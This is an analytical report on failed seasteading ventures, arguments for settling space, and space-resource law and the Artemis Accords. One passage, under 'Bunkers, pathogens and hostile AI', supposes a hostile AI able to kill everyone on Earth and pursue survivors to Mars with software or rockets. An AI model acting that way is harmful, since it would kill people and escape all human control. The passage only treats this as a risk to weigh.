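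Friedman and Taylor conceded, citing Lee, that work and social ties limit mobility far more than the cost of moving does, and that movable houses would therefore have "only a minor effect on competition". They hoped businesses would create more competition, because some can relocate more easily. Under their theory, only a few customers need to be mobile, because a firm that wants to keep its least loyal customers has to improve its product for everyone.

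That last step works for a shop that charges everyone the same price, but a government can tax people differently. It can give a tax break to a shipping company that threatens to leave and collect the difference from a schoolteacher who cannot leave. Competition for mobile residents might then make the others worse off, a possibility Friedman and Taylor do not address.

Friedman and Taylor's best evidence comes from the Bajau Laut, sea nomads of Southeast Asia who lived entirely on their boats until the 1950s. Each boat held one family, and between five and fifty families moored together without any formal authority. Groups that fell out with their neighbours left. Slave raiders made the moorings dangerous, so communities allied with coastal lords, who offered protection in return for trade. If a lord demanded too much, they could turn to another along the coast. Friedman and Taylor conclude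 that this competition secured the Bajau Laut decent terms, even though people on land looked down on them. Mobility can therefore work as the theory predicts, but these families needed little more than a safe anchorage, fresh water, firewood and someone to trade with, and even they needed a protector on land. A software company with forty employees and their children would face many more obstacles to moving.

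### Blueseed and French Polynesia

Five notable ventures followed. As of December 2026 none has produced a permanent community outside the control of a state.

Blueseed had the clearest business case. Max Marty and Dario Mutabdzija, who met while working at the Seasteading Institute, planned to anchor a ship off the coast near Silicon Valley, just beyond the American territorial sea. Foreign entrepreneurs could live and work aboard without a US work visa and take a ferry to meet investors. The ship would have flown a foreign flag, but it would have stayed in the American exclusive economic zone for a commercial purpose, so the United States could have claimed authority over it as an installation. American officials could more easily have denied the residents entry to the country, which would have made the ship useless to them.

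Blueseed's founders never found enough investors to pay for a ship. They had put the project on hold by 2014 and have not revived it. A proposed visa for start-up founders may also have deterred investors, since it would have made the ship pointless. The project's whole value came from one defect in American law, which Congress could have fixed at any time.

By then the institute itself no longer insisted on building on the high seas. In 2013 it began looking for a country that would let it build a floating city in territorial waters, where construction would be easier and supplies closer. A crowdfunding campaign raised $27,082 from 291 people, and the institute used the money to commission an engineering study from a Dutch firm.

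French Polynesia, a self-governing French territory in the Pacific, seemed a good match because rising seas threaten its islands and it had calm lagoons and a fibre-optic cable. In January 2017 its housing minister signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute for a "seazone" with its own rules. The institute set up a company, Blue Frontiers, to build a prototype. The local government has as much authority over a lagoon as over dry land, so the project depended on its goodwill.

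The goodwill lasted less than a year. In 2017 hundreds of people marched in Tahiti against what they called techno-colonialism, and some feared for their fishing grounds. Marc Collins Chen, who had helped bring the institute in, told Baxter that the engineering went well but that the request for exemptions from tax and labour law made the deal untenable. He came to think the Americans imagined an island where technology billionaires would live under few rules and rely on French Polynesia's resources. In early 2018, with an election approaching, the government said that the memorandum was not a legal document and had expired at the end of 2017. Baxter calls it a seven-year agreement, which is hard to reconcile with that expiry date.

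Blue Frontiers looked for another host, and in November 2018 it tried to raise $3 million by selling a cryptocurrency. The sale failed, and the company has announced no construction since. Collins Chen now works for Oceanix, which plans a floating district off Busan under ordinary South Korean authority. He no longer seeks separate laws, having learned that asking a country for even a "tiny part of their sovereignty" is a disaster. He said in September 2025 that construction would start in 2026.

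### The dwelling off Thailand

In *Seasteading and Its Critics* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Friedman predicted that the United States would intervene in seasteads only over a short list of activities, such as weapons research, harbouring terrorists, exporting drugs and anonymous banking. He argued that a seastead that banned these could stay on friendly terms with the world's strongest navy. He added that if states would not tolerate freedom even on the high seas, nowhere was safe.

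The Thai navy tested this prediction in April 2019. Chad Elwartowski, an American software engineer and bitcoin investor, and his partner, Supranee Thepdet, had been living on and off in an octagonal fibreglass cabin off Phuket. The cabin was about six metres across and stood on a floating 20-metre steel pillar. Rüdiger Koch, a German engineer, had built it, and bitcoin profits had paid for it. Their venture, Ocean Builders, hoped to add more cabins.

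According to Simpson, the Thai government found that the couple had installed the structure without approval and that their plan for an independent community threatened Thailand's sovereignty, an offence that can carry life imprisonment or death. Nobody accused them of anything on Friedman's list. The couple fled on a sailboat, and the navy seized and dismantled their home.

The couple maintained that the cabin had stood outside Thai territorial waters. Lynch puts it about 12 nautical miles from the coast, close to the limit, so they may have been right. That would not have helped them much, because the cabin would still have been in Thailand's exclusive economic zone, and they would have had to argue that it served no economic purpose and did not interfere with Thailand's rights there. Their plan for a larger community weakened that argument considerably. Thailand's talk of a new state inside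 its territorial waters looks exaggerated for a cabin housing two people, but it had a much stronger basis for demanding a permit.

Friedman had asked what would provoke the United States. The coastal state matters more for a home in warm, fairly calm water near an airport, and that state may object to the declaration of independence itself.

### The *Satoshi* and the SeaPods

Ocean Builders moved to Panama and became more ambitious. In October 2020 it announced that it had bought a cruise ship, the *Pacific Dawn*, and would rename it the *Satoshi* after the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. In *Announcing the Crypto Cruise Ship*, the Seasteading Institute listed 777 passenger cabins and room for 2,020 people, and promised that 200 cabins would be ready within 90 days. It thought the purchase had brought seasteading forward by at least five years. Buying a finished ship removed most of the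 engineering problem that had stopped the 200-person resort.

Ocean Builders planned to moor the ship in the Gulf of Panama as a floating home for small businesses and people who worked online. It first offered cabins for sale at about $25,000 to $55,000, according to Cruise Ship Portal's *CRYPTO SHIP SATOSHI* (2020), then switched to renting them by the day, week, month or year. The switch suggests that few people wanted to buy, although demand was never fairly tested because the ship never opened.

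Ocean Builders had a ship, had paid for a dry-dock overhaul and had hired a management company before it discovered that it could not get insurance. Shipowners usually cover their liabilities to crew, passengers and third parties through mutual associations called P&I clubs, the largest of which belong to one international group. Cruise Industry News' *Crypto Cruise Ship Project Dead; Ship Sold for Scrap* (2020) reported that the company searched exhaustively but found no club in that group that would insure the ship. According to The Maritime Executive's *Satoshi Floating Communing on Former Cruise Ship Sold for Scrap*, the ship could not have a crew without insurance, and without a crew it would lose its safety classification and its flag. Grant Romundt, the head of Ocean Builders, admitted that he had been wrong to assume that insuring a stationary residential ship would be easy.

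The company sold the ship for scrap on 18 December 2020, about six weeks after taking delivery, while it was still on its way to Panama. The Seasteading Institute's *How the Grinch Stole the Cruise Ship* says that 37 people had been hired as crew. The ship was not scrapped. A cruise operator acquired it in 2021 and returned it to service carrying holidaymakers.

Private insurers, rather than any government, stopped the *Satoshi*. In Friedman's theory, states are the main barrier to entry, but moving the ship farther out to sea would have done little to reassure the insurers. An underwriter wants to know who inspects the vessel, which courts will hear a claim and how a thousand residents will get off in a fire. For ordinary ships, flag states and classification societies answer most of these questions. Seasteaders who want to escape official oversight have to persuade an insurer to accept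 a substitute for it.

Ocean Builders survived by lowering its aims. At a marina on Panama's Caribbean coast, it makes SeaPods, floating homes raised above the water on a column. They are the movement's most successful product so far, and they are in Panama's waters and subject to its law. Gramlich told Baxter in 2025 that the builders had done solid work, partly because they had chosen waters near the equator, where hurricanes are rare, and partly because they had given up "the silliness that comes with people trying to found their own governments". He described the SeaPods as houseboats.

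The Seasteading Institute still exists on paper, but Baxter got no reply from its official email address. Ephemerisle, now independent of the institute, still takes place every July.

### Tax refuges that depend on the land

Critics have long suspected that seasteads are a way for rich people to stop paying for the societies that made them rich. Prospect wrote that Friedman saw the sea largely as a last refuge from taxes and regulations. Peter Newman, a professor of sustainability in Australia, once called the idea "apartheid of the worst kind". He told Baxter that seasteaders who fell seriously ill or suffered storm damage would rush to the nearest city and demand its services.

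Gramlich's own account of the costs suggests that seasteaders would depend on others. A house on the open ocean might cost about a million dollars, he said, and its owner would have to import food, water and diesel, because there are few fish in the middle of the ocean and desalination takes energy. Ship captains have a duty to help anyone in distress at sea, and coastal states run rescue services, so seasteaders could expect to be rescued even if they had paid no tax.

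Seasteaders reply that their project would help people other than the rich. Friedman has suggested that floating nations could take in economic migrants from poor countries and minorities fleeing persecution. Joe Quirk of the Seasteading Institute told Guernica that floating islands could house people displaced by rising seas, which could rise about six feet by 2100. Friedman and Taylor add that people who stay on land would also gain, because their governments would face competition and could copy whatever worked.

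The charge of dependence is weaker than the charge about taxes. Singapore imports most of its food and isn't called a parasite, because it pays for it. A seastead could likewise buy hospital care and contribute to the cost of rescue. The charge about taxes is harder to answer, though its force depends on the residents' nationality. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American would save less by moving to sea than a Briton might. No seasteader has yet built anything for the poor. Blueseed was for start-up founders, the *Satoshi* was for people who could work from a laptop, and the French Polynesian agreement collapsed over a request for exemptions from tax and labour law. The movement could still serve migrants, but its record so far fits the critics' description better than its own.

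### Zones on land

Thiel grew more doubtful. Reason's *Is the Seasteading Dream Really Dead?* quotes him as still attracted to new countries but finding it "very hard to get this to work". Friedman turned to land, where his fund, Pronomos Capital, invests in charter cities, which he and Taylor had faulted in 2012 for needing a government's consent. Its best-known investment, Próspera, has apartments, a golf course and an experimental clinic, which is more than any seastead has achieved, and it got them because a Honduran government once agreed to the zone. By turning to land, founders concede that the hardest part of starting a government is getting an existing state to allow it, which better platforms do not solve. They also face the catch-22 they went to sea to avoid. Lynch reports that the Honduran officials who set up the zones tried to bind their successors by tying the zones' legal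 framework to international agreements, so that any government that abolished the zones would face legal action. Honduras still announced in 2024 that it would leave the World Bank's arbitration centre, where Próspera had brought its claim, and the Honduran Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional that September.

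## The case for settling space and its tests, 1974 to 2026

Seasteaders mainly promised benefits to the people who would move, while advocates of settling space claim that it would also benefit people who stay on Earth and people not yet born. Some argue that a growing civilization needs more room than one planet has. Others want a second home for humanity in case something destroys the first, or think that an enormous future population would be good in itself.

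### Room to grow

O'Neill's version of the growth argument began in 1969, almost as a joke, with an exercise for physics students at Princeton. According to Simberg's *The Return of the Space Visionaries*, the question was whether Earth is the best location for a growing industrial civilization. O'Neill decided it was not, and he considered the usual alternative, another planet, a mental "hangup". In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed pairs of cylinders about four miles across and 16 miles long, each turning once every two minutes.

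The first, much smaller habitat would hold 10,000 people. O'Neill thought it could be ready by 1988 for about $31 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme had cost. About 98 percent of its mass would come from the Moon, because moving a kilogram from there to the building site takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed to move it from Earth.

O'Neill tested the idea on a deliberately bad case, in which the population kept growing at 1.98 percent a year, the rate of the late 1960s. At that rate, it would multiply 20,000-fold in a little over 500 years. He calculated that the asteroid belt held enough material to house all those people and that the moons of the outer planets held enough for another 500 years of growth, though at the same rate the moons would last only about 330 years. He hoped that growth would slow long before then, and it has already fallen below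 1 percent a year.

O'Neill's predicted dates were wrong because launches stayed expensive. In *Space Colonies*, O'Neill (1976) expected settlers to pay off their habitat by building satellites that would supply solar power to Earth, and he counted on the Space Shuttle to make the early stages cheap. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, his 1977 book assumed $10 million per Shuttle launch, but one accounting in 1985 put the full cost as high as $180 million. This error about transport costs does not affect his calculations about materials and sunlight.

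Bezos read that book several times in high school. His argument is more about energy than crowding. In 2018 he told Boyle, a journalist at GeekWire, that a human body runs on about 100 watts, but a person in a rich country uses about 11,000 once industry, transport and hospitals are included. In his 2019 speech, according to TechTheLead, he said energy use was growing 3 percent a year. A solar farm the size of Nevada could meet today's demand, he said, but within a couple of hundred years the panels would have to cover the planet. He called this "just arithmetic" and, according to Gizmodo Australia, answered people who put their hopes in efficiency by saying that the forecast already assumes it will improve.

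The arithmetic is roughly right. Earth's surface is about 1,800 times the area of Nevada, or just under eleven doublings. In OurPlnt's *Going to Space to benefit Earth (Jeff Bezos)*, Bezos says energy use doubles every 25 years. At that rate, the panels would cover the whole surface, oceans included, in about 270 years.

The same method shows how much time settlement would buy. If energy use is E today and grows at a rate g each year, it reaches a limit L after

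t = ln(L/E) / ln(1 + g) years.

In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy puts the world's current energy use at 18 terawatts (trillion watts). About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, and the Sun emits about two billion times that amount.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | Years until use equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 920 | 3,080 |
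| 2.3% (tenfold per century) | 400 | 1,330 |
| 3% | 310 | 1,040 |

At Bezos's growth rate, an energy supply two billion times larger would allow about 730 more years of growth. Murphy, a physicist, extends the 2.3 percent case and finds that energy use would match the output of every star in the Milky Way some 1,100 years after it matched the Sun's. That cannot happen, because even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Settlement therefore postpones the end of growth in energy use but cannot prevent it. Still, seven centuries is a long time, and few people would reject those extra centuries of growth because it would eventually end.

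Waste heat is a better argument for Bezos's plan than solar panels are. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Today this adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. But Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated that if energy use grew by around 1 percent a year, waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, even without fossil fuels. Switching to fusion would not help, but moving heavy industry into space, as both O'Neill and Bezos propose, would.

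The heat limit also restricts how much settlement could help people who stay on Earth. Energy beamed down from space would warm the planet too, so energy use on Earth would still have to level off, and only people and factories elsewhere could go on using more.

Bezos presents the choice as one between "dynamism and growth" and "stasis and rationing", and says rationing would give everyone's grandchildren worse lives. He leaves out a third possibility, in which energy use levels off at a high level and the population stops growing, so that later generations have as much energy per person as their grandparents did. Bezos rightly told Boyle that freezing energy use now would leave out people who do not yet enjoy 11,000 watts. But supplying eight billion people with 11,000 watts each would take about 90 terawatts, which is five times today's use and roughly a two-thousandth of the sunlight that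 reaches Earth. Fairness to the poor therefore requires much more energy, but not nearly enough to make leaving Earth necessary.

Economies might also keep growing without using ever more energy. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), a modelling study from the University of Chicago, found that waste heat could stop growth within a few hundred years or never, depending on which plausible assumptions are used. Murphy doubts that economies can grow for long without using more energy. If physical goods made up half the economy and stopped growing while the whole economy grew tenfold in a century, their share would shrink to 5 percent, and to half a percent a century later. Food and fuel would become almost free, and one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that growth has to end and that societies should prepare for it. He and Bezos start from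 nearly the same calculations but reach opposite conclusions, because Bezos considers a world without growth "a very bad future" and Murphy thinks people could live well in one.

Bezos's growth argument is a good case for industry in space but a weaker one for settlement. In 2025, he forecast that millions of people would live in space by about 2045, mostly because they wanted to. "We don't need people to live in space," he said, according to Fortune (2025), since robots could do the work much more cheaply. SpaceX now uses the growth argument as well. In its prospectus, the company aims for "Kardashev Type II status", meaning a civilization that uses its star's full energy output (the last column of the table above). The first step it describes is a fleet of solar-powered computing satellites with nobody aboard.

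### Insurance against extinction

Musk argues that people must live beyond Earth if humanity is to survive. At a conference in Guadalajara in September 2016, he said humanity could either stay on Earth until something wiped it out or become "a spacefaring civilisation, and a multi-planetary species", as The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Mars mission* reported. His 2017 paper, *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, repeated the choice and added that he had no "immediate doomsday prophecy". He wanted a self-sustaining city of a million people on Mars, according to The Watchers' *Musk explains how to make humans a multiplanetary species* (2016).

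At the time, he thought the Moon was a poor substitute for Mars because it is small and airless, has fewer resources, and has a day that lasts 28 Earth days (quoted in Jenkins, 2017). SpaceX turned to the Moon anyway in 2026, calling it a stepping stone. In its prospectus, the company still makes the survival argument, promising "species-level redundancy" so that humans do not share the fate of the dinosaurs.

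A Mars city is better described as redundancy than as insurance. Fire insurance pays the person whose house burned down, but a Mars city would help only its own residents and whoever came after them, not the people who died in a catastrophe on Earth.

A simple formula shows how much protection a settlement might add:

net reduction in extinction risk = R × s × q − d

Let R be the chance that some disaster kills everyone on Earth over a given period, such as a century. Let s be the share of that risk that a self-sufficient settlement would survive, q the chance that the settlement becomes self-sufficient in time, and d any new risk that settling space creates. If R is 10 percent, s is 10 percent and q is 20 percent, settlement cuts the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, from 10 percent to 9.8, before accounting for d. Nobody has measured these inputs, and all the numbers here and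 below are illustrations.

| Case | R | s | q | d | Net reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Self-sufficiency is likely | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Most disasters miss the settlement | 10% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Nearly every disaster reaches it | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Earth is safer to begin with | 2% | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
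| Settling space adds some risk | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.3 points | −0.1 |

Because R, s and q are multiplied together, doubling any of them doubles the gain. But s and q matter most in practice, since a reasonable person could put either almost anywhere between zero and one. The new risk d is subtracted in full whether or not the settlement becomes self-sufficient, so in the starting case an added risk of one in 500 would cancel the whole benefit.

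Musk's target of a million people is at best a rough guide to q, because a city that size could still depend on supplies from Earth. *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his share award requires both a settlement of a million people and a SpaceX valuation of $7.5 trillion. Neither condition requires the settlement to survive without Earth, so he could collect the shares without providing any of the protection that SpaceX tells investors it wants. Self-sufficiency also depends on whether people can stay healthy and raise children there, which nobody knows.

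### Bunkers, pathogens and hostile AI

The value of s depends on what is likely to kill everyone. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs left Earth with breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity, all of which Mars lacks. A sealed shelter underground or on the seabed, stocked with several years of food and the tools to start farming again, could probably outlast most of the disasters that a Mars town could, and builders could reach it by truck or ship. If governments built such shelters, a settlement would add protection only against disasters that killed everyone in the shelters too.

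The best reply is that shelters would be neglected. People have little reason to maintain a bunker through fifty years without a disaster, and a government short of money might let the food expire, whereas settlers would maintain their habitat because they lived in it. People leaving a shelter would also face the same damaged planet, and possibly enemies. These are real advantages for Mars, but a country that could afford a Mars city could also afford to pay people to live in shelters in turns. Neglect is a risk for Mars too, because taxpayers or shareholders would have to keep funding the city for decades before it could support itself.

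Distance gives a Mars settlement some protection against disease. The trip takes months, so passengers with a fast-acting infection would fall ill on the way, and the settlement could refuse to let them in. However, an engineered pathogen might cause no symptoms for a year, and an attacker could carry it there.

Hostile AI would be harder to escape by settling Mars. Radio signals reach Mars within minutes, and an AI system capable of killing everyone on Earth could presumably send software or rockets after the survivors. A Mars city might be especially exposed because, as Roytburg notes, building it would require AI-run robots on Mars. The prospectus relies on AI to speed up settlement and hardly treats it as a danger that a settlement would have to survive.

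Millions of kilometres of empty space would protect a settlement much better from an accident than from an enemy who wants to reach it. Suppose that engineered pathogens and AI account for eight of the ten percentage points in R, and that a settlement would survive 5 percent of those disasters and 30 percent of the rest. Then s is 10 percent, as in the starting case. Someone who worries mainly about asteroids and supervolcanoes should use a higher s, but also a much lower R, because such disasters are very rare.

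### Whether expansion would bring war

O'Neill hoped settlement would make war less likely. He thought most recent wars were largely fights over limited land, and space offered plenty more. Habitats would also run on sunlight instead of nuclear reactors, so no one would be tempted to build bombs from reactor by-products.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues the opposite in *Dark Skies* (2020). In his view, enthusiasts overlook the main effect of rockets so far, which has been to make it possible to deliver nuclear weapons anywhere in under an hour. Further expansion would add to the danger, because a civilization that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it, and spacecraft carrying heavy cargo at interplanetary speeds are potential weapons. Independent settlements would develop their own interests and quarrels with Earth, with no government above both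 sides. Deudney would put arms control and the care of Earth first and give up settlement for the foreseeable future.

In a 2018 article, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that as people spread through space, they would come to differ in culture, technology and eventually biology, until they could no longer judge one another's intentions. A shared government could not keep the peace between settlements so far apart that messages take years to arrive. Each side would then have reason to strike first, for fear that the other might. Torres concluded that expansion could bring endless conflict and suffering, and that humanity should delay it or perhaps never attempt it.

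Torres's argument fits a galaxy full of civilizations better than a town on Mars, which could exchange messages with Earth within an hour. Deudney's argument applies much sooner. Defenders of settlement can answer that a young settlement could not fight Earth because Earth could stop its supply ships, but such a settlement would not survive Earth's destruction either. Once it was independent enough to serve as a backup, it could also be a military rival, so the benefit in the formula and much of the added risk would arrive together.

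The size of d is mostly guesswork. Countries on Earth have lived for decades within range of each other's missiles, and a Mars government might manage it too. But the technology for moving asteroids could exist decades before any settlement was self-sufficient, and until then people would bear the new risk without getting any protection.

### The value of a vast future

Bezos often says that a trillion people would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. Gizmodo Australia complained that he never really explained what he meant. The simplest reading is that more people would produce more works of genius for everyone to enjoy. Some philosophers make the more radical argument that the additional lives would be valuable whether or not they produced any geniuses.

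Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that, with very advanced technology, the reachable universe could support a huge number of happy people. Each year of delay in settling it would therefore prevent an immense number of good lives. Bostrom still told utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, to put safety ahead of speed, even though the loss from delay seems to be a reason to hurry.

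If the resources within reach stay usable for a billion years, starting to settle space a century late would waste one ten-millionth of them. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point would waste a hundredth of them on average, as much as a delay of ten million years. Starting a century sooner would therefore be worth it only if the rush added less than a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction.

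That is a problem for founders who want to move quickly, such as Bezos, who told Boyle, "We don't have a lot of time." They could answer that waiting is also risky, because a rich and peaceful civilization with working rockets may not exist in every century. But this is a reason to keep the ability to settle space, which is much less demanding than building a city on Mars by mid-century.

According to *Astronomical waste*, an article on the EA Forum, a site about doing the most good, writers who use Bostrom's phrase now usually mean the loss if humanity never expands at all, which was not his main meaning. Used this way, the argument makes even 0.2 percentage points of protection look immensely valuable. But it magnifies d just as much, so it makes the decision to settle space more important without showing whether settlement makes extinction less likely.

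The argument also depends on the disputed ethical view that creating additional happy people is good. Many people believe that it is good to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people, since nobody suffers from never having existed. They would still consider extinction terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but they would have much less reason to care whether the solar system eventually held ten billion people or a trillion. Anyone who does count future lives also has to count the miserable ones, which is why Torres treats the prospect of a vast future as a warning.

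### What else the money could do

Critics of space programmes have long argued that the money would be better spent elsewhere. "Not a penny for this nutty fantasy," Senator William Proxmire said when asked about public funding for O'Neill's ideas. In the formula, cutting R from 10 percent to 2 percent by making Earth safer would remove eight percentage points of risk, forty times what settlement removes in the starting case. Nobody knows how to make Earth that much safer, but a much smaller improvement might still be a better use of the money. If a settlement cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.2 points, a $20 billion programme against engineered pandemics that cut it by only 0.02 points would reduce risk five times as much per dollar.

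Bezos replies that people can work on immediate and long-range problems at the same time. The Space Review reported that he named poverty and the environment among the immediate ones and said that the long-range ones need work now because they take so long to solve. He told Boyle that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon stock a year, mostly for Blue Origin. His critics cannot assume that he would otherwise have spent that money on vaccines. Their objection is stronger for the public money that both companies receive, because a legislature chooses between funding rockets and funding vaccines.

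Settlers might eventually pay their own way. Simberg compares the physicist Freeman Dyson's old estimate of about $150,000 per settler, in today's money, with Musk's target ticket price of about $200,000, roughly the price of an American house. A million tickets at Musk's price would bring in $200 billion, which would pay for the journey but leave open who would build the city.

SpaceX's shareholders also bear an opportunity cost, though SpaceX had told them its plans before they bought their shares. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, warned that even if Starlink earned tens of billions of dollars a year, the money "may be squandered on sending people to Mars", according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*.

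### Whether founders should lead

None of the arguments so far depends on a billionaire building the settlement. One built by the United Nations would protect humanity from asteroids just as well. The case for billionaire founders is that governments have not tried to build one in the half century since Apollo.

Simberg blames the way governments work. He says Apollo was a centralized race against the Soviet Union, and political support faded as soon as the United States won. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed sending people back to the Moon and on to Mars. NASA asked the heads of its existing programmes how to do it, and each called their own programme indispensable. Cost estimates reached $400 billion, and the plan failed. Bezos thinks Apollo came too early to last, and he feared that a rush to Mars would end the same way, with a parade and then "50 years of nothing". A wealthy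 founder committed to one goal can keep pursuing it through several changes of president.

Private companies have the better record on cost. SpaceX, citing NASA, puts the first Falcon 9 at about $2,700 per kilogram launched, compared with a historical average of $18,500. By March 2026, SpaceX had flown a single booster 34 times. The company also accepts failures that a public agency would struggle to defend. Several of Starship's 12 test flights between 2023 and May 2026 ended in explosions. NASA's early contracts helped SpaceX considerably, so some of the credit for the company's record belongs to good government purchasing.

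Taking risks is harder to admire when the rockets carry people. The Scientific American opinion article *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies* points out that Florida has shielded space companies from liability for deaths and injuries in spaceflight. It also raises the question of how founders who resist regulators on Earth would behave out of their reach. If a company broke the law on Mars, a government's only remedy might be to stop the supply ships, which could kill everyone there. Even that threat would not work against the self-sufficient settlement Musk wants, so achieving it would remove the last outside check on whoever ran the settlement.

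If Deudney is even partly right, settling space adds some risk for everyone on Earth, and a founder who controls his company can impose that risk without their consent. Voters can remove a government that makes such a decision badly, but they have no such power over SpaceX's leadership.

Most of the evidence for private leadership concerns transport. Cheap, reliable rockets are a good reason to let companies fly people to Mars, but they don't give those companies a claim to govern the settlement. A group of governments could buy the flights and run the settlement themselves, though they would decide more slowly and a later legislature might cancel it. Bezos told Boyle that settling space would take thousands of companies over many decades. Settlers would be much safer with that many companies, because they could turn to a competitor for air, housing or a ticket home. SpaceX dominates launches,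 however, so such competition is still far off.

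## National laws for private activity in space, 2015 to 2026

The Outer Space Treaty leaves national governments to decide what a company may own in space and which officials supervise it. At least four countries, starting with the United States in 2015, have passed laws that let companies keep what they mine, but none of these laws grants land. Governments have moved more slowly on supervision. As of December 2026, no American agency has clear power over what happens inside a private habitat on the Moon, although SpaceX and Blue Origin are American companies.

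### What a company may keep

President Barack Obama signed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act in November 2015. The act allows American citizens and companies to own, use and sell resources they recover in space for commercial purposes. It covers only non-living resources, so a company could own water it pumped from the ground on Mars but not any microbes in it. Congress specified that the United States was not claiming sovereignty, exclusive rights or ownership over any celestial body.

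The company's right begins only when it has obtained the material. If it spends $500 million finding an ice deposit on the Moon and then extracts 100 tonnes, it owns those 100 tonnes. The rest of the deposit belongs to nobody, and a competitor could start drilling nearby. The act therefore helps buyers of the ice more than investors in the search.

Defenders of the act compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where no state may own the water but fishers own their catch. States have acted as if this were right. The United States and the Soviet Union both treated the Moon rocks they brought home as their property, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned a few grains of the Soviet lunar soil for $442,500. Critics reply that lunar ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself. If a company removed all the ice from a crater, other states would still be free to go there but would have little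 reason to. The treaty allows states to use space but forbids them to appropriate it, and it does not define the boundary between the two. The comparison with fishing fits samples better than it fits a scarce deposit that one company could use up.

Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law declaring that space resources can be owned. A company needs a registered office in Luxembourg and a minister's authorization for each mission, and the government must supervise the work. The United Arab Emirates passed a space law in 2019 that requires a permit and lets the cabinet set the terms for extracting and trading resources. Under Japan's 2021 law, a company submits a plan to the government and owns whatever it extracts under the approved plan. All three countries tie ownership to a licence, while the American act provides for ownership but creates no licence for mining.

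In November 2022, Japan issued an early license under its law to ispace, a Tokyo company. It allowed ispace to collect a little lunar soil and sell it to NASA for $5,000 without bringing it back to Earth. The price was token because NASA mainly wanted to set a precedent for such sales. The company's landers crashed in April 2023 and June 2025 before they could collect any soil.

Legal certainty has not been enough to create an industry. Planetary Resources, an American asteroid-mining firm, had lobbied for the 2015 act, which gave it the right to own metal it took from asteroids, but it had no affordable way to fetch any. Luxembourg invested €12 million in the firm. Planetary Resources ran short of money, a blockchain company bought what remained in 2018, and Luxembourg lost its stake.

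Some countries without such laws have not accepted that four governments can settle the matter for everyone. The UN's committee on outer space is still discussing principles for space resources. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the committee scheduled six extra meetings and held the first on 24 September 2026. The committee works by consensus, so any member can hold up a draft.

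### The Artemis Accords and safety zones

In October 2020, without waiting for the UN, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon, Mars and other bodies. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which is the American position on mining. By August 2026, 70 countries had signed, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). The accords are not legally binding, do not amend the Outer Space Treaty and set up no body to enforce them. China and Russia, which plan a Moon base together, have not signed.

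The accords also introduce safety zones, which are areas around an operation where someone else's activity could cause harmful interference, for example by spraying a solar array with dust from a rocket landing. A country that sets one up should announce it, explain it and base its size on the actual hazard. Others should give notice and coordinate before they enter. The signatories also promise to respect the treaty's rule of free access, so a safety zone does not formally give a country the right to keep others out.

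Critics worry that such zones could turn into territory. NASA recommended in 2011 that visiting spacecraft land at least two kilometres from the Apollo sites. A circle with that radius covers about 12.6 square kilometres, which is a tiny part of the Moon but could include the whole of a valuable site. The astrophysicist Martin Elvis and two colleagues estimated in 2016 that the best sites, the peaks near the poles that get almost constant sunlight, cover only about one square kilometre in total. If someone put a single delicate telescope on one of these peaks, everyone else could have to keep away, and the telescope's owner would control the peak without claiming it.

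Under the accords, a safety zone is supposed to end when the operation does. That limits the zone around a three-year drilling project, but a settlement's zone would last as long as people lived there and would grow with every new landing pad and power plant.

The accords are even weaker for a founder acting alone. They cover civil space programmes, and governments are to apply them through their own missions and contracts with companies working on their behalf. If SpaceX built a habitat for NASA, the accords would apply through the contract. If it built a city for itself, they would apply only if the US government made them a condition of a licence, and no licence for such a city exists yet.

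### Whether a company can own land

Some advocates of settlement think companies can already own the ground itself. Rainer Zitelmann, a German historian, and Alexander Salter, an American economist, argue that Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids only "national" appropriation and so binds only states. Their best textual evidence is the Moon Agreement of 1979, which expressly forbids companies and individuals from owning the surface. Its drafters would hardly have needed to write that if the earlier treaty had already forbidden it.

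The board of the International Institute of Space Law, an association of specialists, rejected this reading in 2004. It reasoned that Article VI counts a company's activities as national ones, so a company's land claim would be a form of national appropriation. This argument is partly circular. Article VI obliges the United States to make SpaceX obey the treaty, but the dispute is over whether the treaty forbids SpaceX to own land.

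The stronger objection is that a title to land needs a state to enforce it. Gregory Nemitz, an American entrepreneur, ran into this problem after he claimed the asteroid Eros. When a NASA probe landed there in 2001, he billed the agency $20 for a century of parking. NASA refused to pay, he sued, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2004 because he had shown no property right that American law recognised. The case is a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who had built a town, because Nemitz had never been to Eros.

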